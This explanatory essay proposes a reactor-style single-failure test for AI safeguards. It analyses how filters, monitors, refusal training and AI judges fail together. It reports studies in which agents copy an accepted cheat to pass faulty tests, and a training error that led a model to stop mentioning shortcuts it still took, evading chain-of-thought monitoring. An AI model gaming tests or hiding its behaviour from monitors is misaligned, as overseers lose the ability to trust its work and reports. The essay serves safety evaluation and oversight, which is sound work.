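Reactor designers test their safeguards on paper by assuming that one fails. A similar rule for AI might require that, for each harm on a developer's list, the safeguards still be enough if any one of them fails. The EU code already calls for a safety margin in case attackers get around the safeguards, and this rule would set the size of that margin.

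A developer would first have to define "fails" and "enough". A pump that fails delivers no water, so in the strictest sense a failed safeguard stops nothing. Defining "enough" requires specifying an attacker and a limit on the attacker's chance of success. For example, the attacker could be the would-be bioterrorist described earlier, with 50 user accounts and six months, and a regulator could accept at most a 10 percent chance that this person gets dangerous help from the model.

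### Removing one safeguard at a time

Consider a public chatbot with four safeguards:

- Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. The model still answers 1 in 20.
- An input filter reads each request before the model does, and misses 1 dangerous request in 10.
- An output monitor reads each answer before the user does, and misses 1 dangerous answer in 10.
- Account controls close an account once the filter or the monitor has flagged it twice.

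The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is realistic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, and monitoring and account enforcement after launch.

If the safeguards fail independently, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets past the first three. The attacker can be flagged 100 times before losing every account. If the account controls fail, the attacker can keep going and, under the table's assumptions, has time for 3,000 requests.

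| Safeguard that fails | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Output monitor | 43% |
| Refusal training | 63% |
| Account controls | 78% |
| Input filter | Almost 100% |

The chatbot meets the limit only when everything works. Losing the input filter is the worst case, even though the output monitor has the same miss rate, because the account controls depend on the filter. One failure in effect disables two safeguards, as a failed switchboard can stop two pumps. Without the filter, the model still refuses 95 percent of the requests, but the output monitor doesn't flag these refusals because they are harmless. The attacker can therefore send more than 2,000 requests before losing the last account.

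The developer could fix much of this by counting refusals as flags, although that would also close some innocent users' accounts. The attacker would then have a 39 percent chance of success without the filter. If identity checks also limited the attacker to five accounts, the chatbot would pass with any one of the first three safeguards missing. It would still fail without the account controls, unless the other three safeguards together let through about one-fourteenth as many requests.

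Developers can run this test on a real system more easily than reactor owners can. They can switch off a filter in a private copy of the system, or train a version of the model without refusals, and then have testers attack the remaining safeguards. But removing safeguards has its own dangers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### When two safeguards share a model

The output monitor might be another copy of the chatbot with different instructions. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, alongside traditional security monitoring, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the shared model counts as one component, its failure removes both the refusals and the monitor. The only remaining safeguard is then a filter that misses 1 request in 10, and the attacker is almost certain to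 succeed.

The two safeguards should still count as more than one, however. A switchboard that loses power stops everything connected to it, while a model misjudges only some requests and may misjudge different ones in each role. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives some idea of the overlap by comparing AI judges, which are models that assess other models' work. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The average for different models was 0.24. Two versions of one model therefore provide more protection than one safeguard but less than two independent ones, and so do two different models.

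*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between safeguards for AI agents. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Four AI judges assessed the actions, as did a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of safeguards | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
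| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, shared causes accounted for about 46 percent of each of the two judges' misses, compared with 10 percent in the earlier example of identical trains. The fixed rules and the AI judge behaved almost as if they were independent.

Yang also found that testing safeguards separately can mislead a developer. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the fixed rules' misses by a fifth. But when Yang combined the fixed rules with any three of the AI judges, the extra rules caught nothing that this combination missed.

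Nobody was trying to get past the safeguards in this study, so the near-independence of the fixed rules may not hold against an attacker who knows them. The rules also missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions in a set from areas they were not written for. Yang also found that for 50 of 112 batches, the AI provider ran a different version of one judge from the one requested, so a developer counting components may not always know which model its monitor is.

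### Models from different developers

Using a monitor from another company might add diversity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different models from different companies are. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, examined the questions both got wrong. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would rarely pick the same one.

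| | Helm | HuggingFace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, as measured | 60% | 42% |
| Added by having the same developer | 2 points | 7 points |

The last row shows that most of the agreement remains when the developers are different, which is a problem for anyone relying on a second vendor. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

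The study measures whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often the second is wrong when the first is, so its results can't be used to calculate a beta factor. It is most relevant to a model that checks another's answers, because a checker that has made the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

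Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform the best single model.

### Training techniques that fail together

Refusal training can also combine several techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that counting each technique as a separate safeguard would be a mistake if they tend to fail together. If each of ten techniques has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion when their failures are independent, but 10 percent when they always fail together.

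Dung and Mai compared seven ways to train or design safe models against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques fit easily into current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers. A second technique replaces many of those ratings with an AI's, based on written principles. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

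- The model's capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

A developer that uses all three techniques therefore has little protection against, for example, a sudden jump in capability, which could defeat them all. Dung and Mai thought two other techniques would complement each other better. One is debate, where AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. The other is representation engineering, which changes patterns inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty. For six of the seven conditions, at least one of the two might hold up, although the cost of debate is uncertain.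 Neither solves the last problem on the list above.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a safety technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as other techniques. The earlier example of adding a third emergency train supports this conclusion. Dung and Mai also argue that if safety techniques tend to fail together, developers should be more cautious with models that could cause a catastrophe.

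The analysis is a set of reasoned judgments, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and it covers neither filters nor monitoring. But it suggests a better version of the candidate rule. A developer could assume one failure condition at a time and remove every safeguard it would defeat, instead of removing one safeguard at a time. Reactor fire rules similarly consider everything one fire could destroy at once. The developer would still have to identify the conditions, as a reactor analyst has to spot a shared cable tray.

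### One accepted cheat

A shared cause can also arise while a system is running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report any task they could not complete.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automated check had labeled accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose file held only honest work.

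The jump from 7 to 94 percent overstates the effect of the teammate's example. The teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence without seeing any cheat. In a later experiment that gives a fairer comparison, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44 percent when the file contained no accepted cheat to 96 percent when it contained one.

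If a faulty check accepts one cheat, a strict analyst would count the copies that follow as part of the same single failure. The analyst would also have to treat every similar agent that reads the file as unreliable, so adding more of these agents would not provide redundancy.

Catching the cheat did not fully solve the problem either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which made it an excellent safeguard by the usual measure, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Removing rejected work from the file might help more, though Vaid did not test this. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the file did not label the cheat "accepted." After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated without that label, compared with 82 percent with it.

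These were harmless programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments are good evidence that agents can spread a failure to each other, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens in ordinary use.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of its safety cases and says its monitoring has so far relied partly on their CoT.

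*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a training error at Google damaged this evidence. Google penalized shortcuts to discourage a model from gaming its tasks, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, the use of shortcut-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

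If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

Training pushes a model toward whatever earns a higher score. A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it can avoid a penalty on its reasoning and still get the reward for finishing the task, so the penalty is more likely to teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts than to stop taking them. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The increase in shortcuts may have had another cause, since ordinary training can also reward them.

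The control room instruments at Three Mile Island similarly misled operators about the stuck relief valve. To allow for hidden failures, reactor analysts assume that they have already happened and then add the single failure. An AI developer that cannot tell whether a model's reasoning is still informative could do the same by giving no credit to a monitor that depends on it. With one more safeguard removed as the single failure, the four-safeguard chatbot would have to pass with the remaining two.

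Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

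A chatbot from one company and a monitor from another could therefore both have been trained with the same kind of error. But developers can check for this error directly, as OpenAI did when it found its own cases with a new automated system. A regulator could require such a check before giving a monitor any credit as a safeguard.

### The case for testing anyway

The evidence for shared failures comes mostly from AI models that check or copy other AI models, but developers can also use safeguards that are not AI models. A program that denies an agent permission to delete files will block the deletion however persuasive the agent's argument is. Yang's fixed rules also had weaknesses, but these were mostly different from the AI judges' weaknesses, as a second safeguard's should be.

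Models from different vendors can also behave very differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer would therefore have to measure how two models fail on its own task rather than rely on which companies made them.

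Human reviewers bring different knowledge and can notice when a request makes no sense. Their main limitation is that they usually see only what an automated monitor sends them, so they can't catch a dangerous conversation that the monitor misses. Reviewing a random sample as well would make them less dependent on the monitor, but they could cover only a small part of the traffic. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and each review takes five minutes, checking one conversation in 1,000 would take more than 100 people working full time.

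A stronger objection to the candidate rule is that an attacker, unlike a random equipment failure, can look for requests that defeat several safeguards at once. Passing the test would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a pair of pumps. The test would still be informative when a chatbot fails it, because a chatbot that cannot cope with the loss of one safeguard is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can defeat two.

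The test would also give outsiders something specific to ask for. A regulator could require a table like the one above for each listed harm, with measured results instead of invented ones. If removing the input filter raised an attacker's chance of success from 5 percent to near certainty, the developer would have to add protection or explain why that filter could be trusted so completely.
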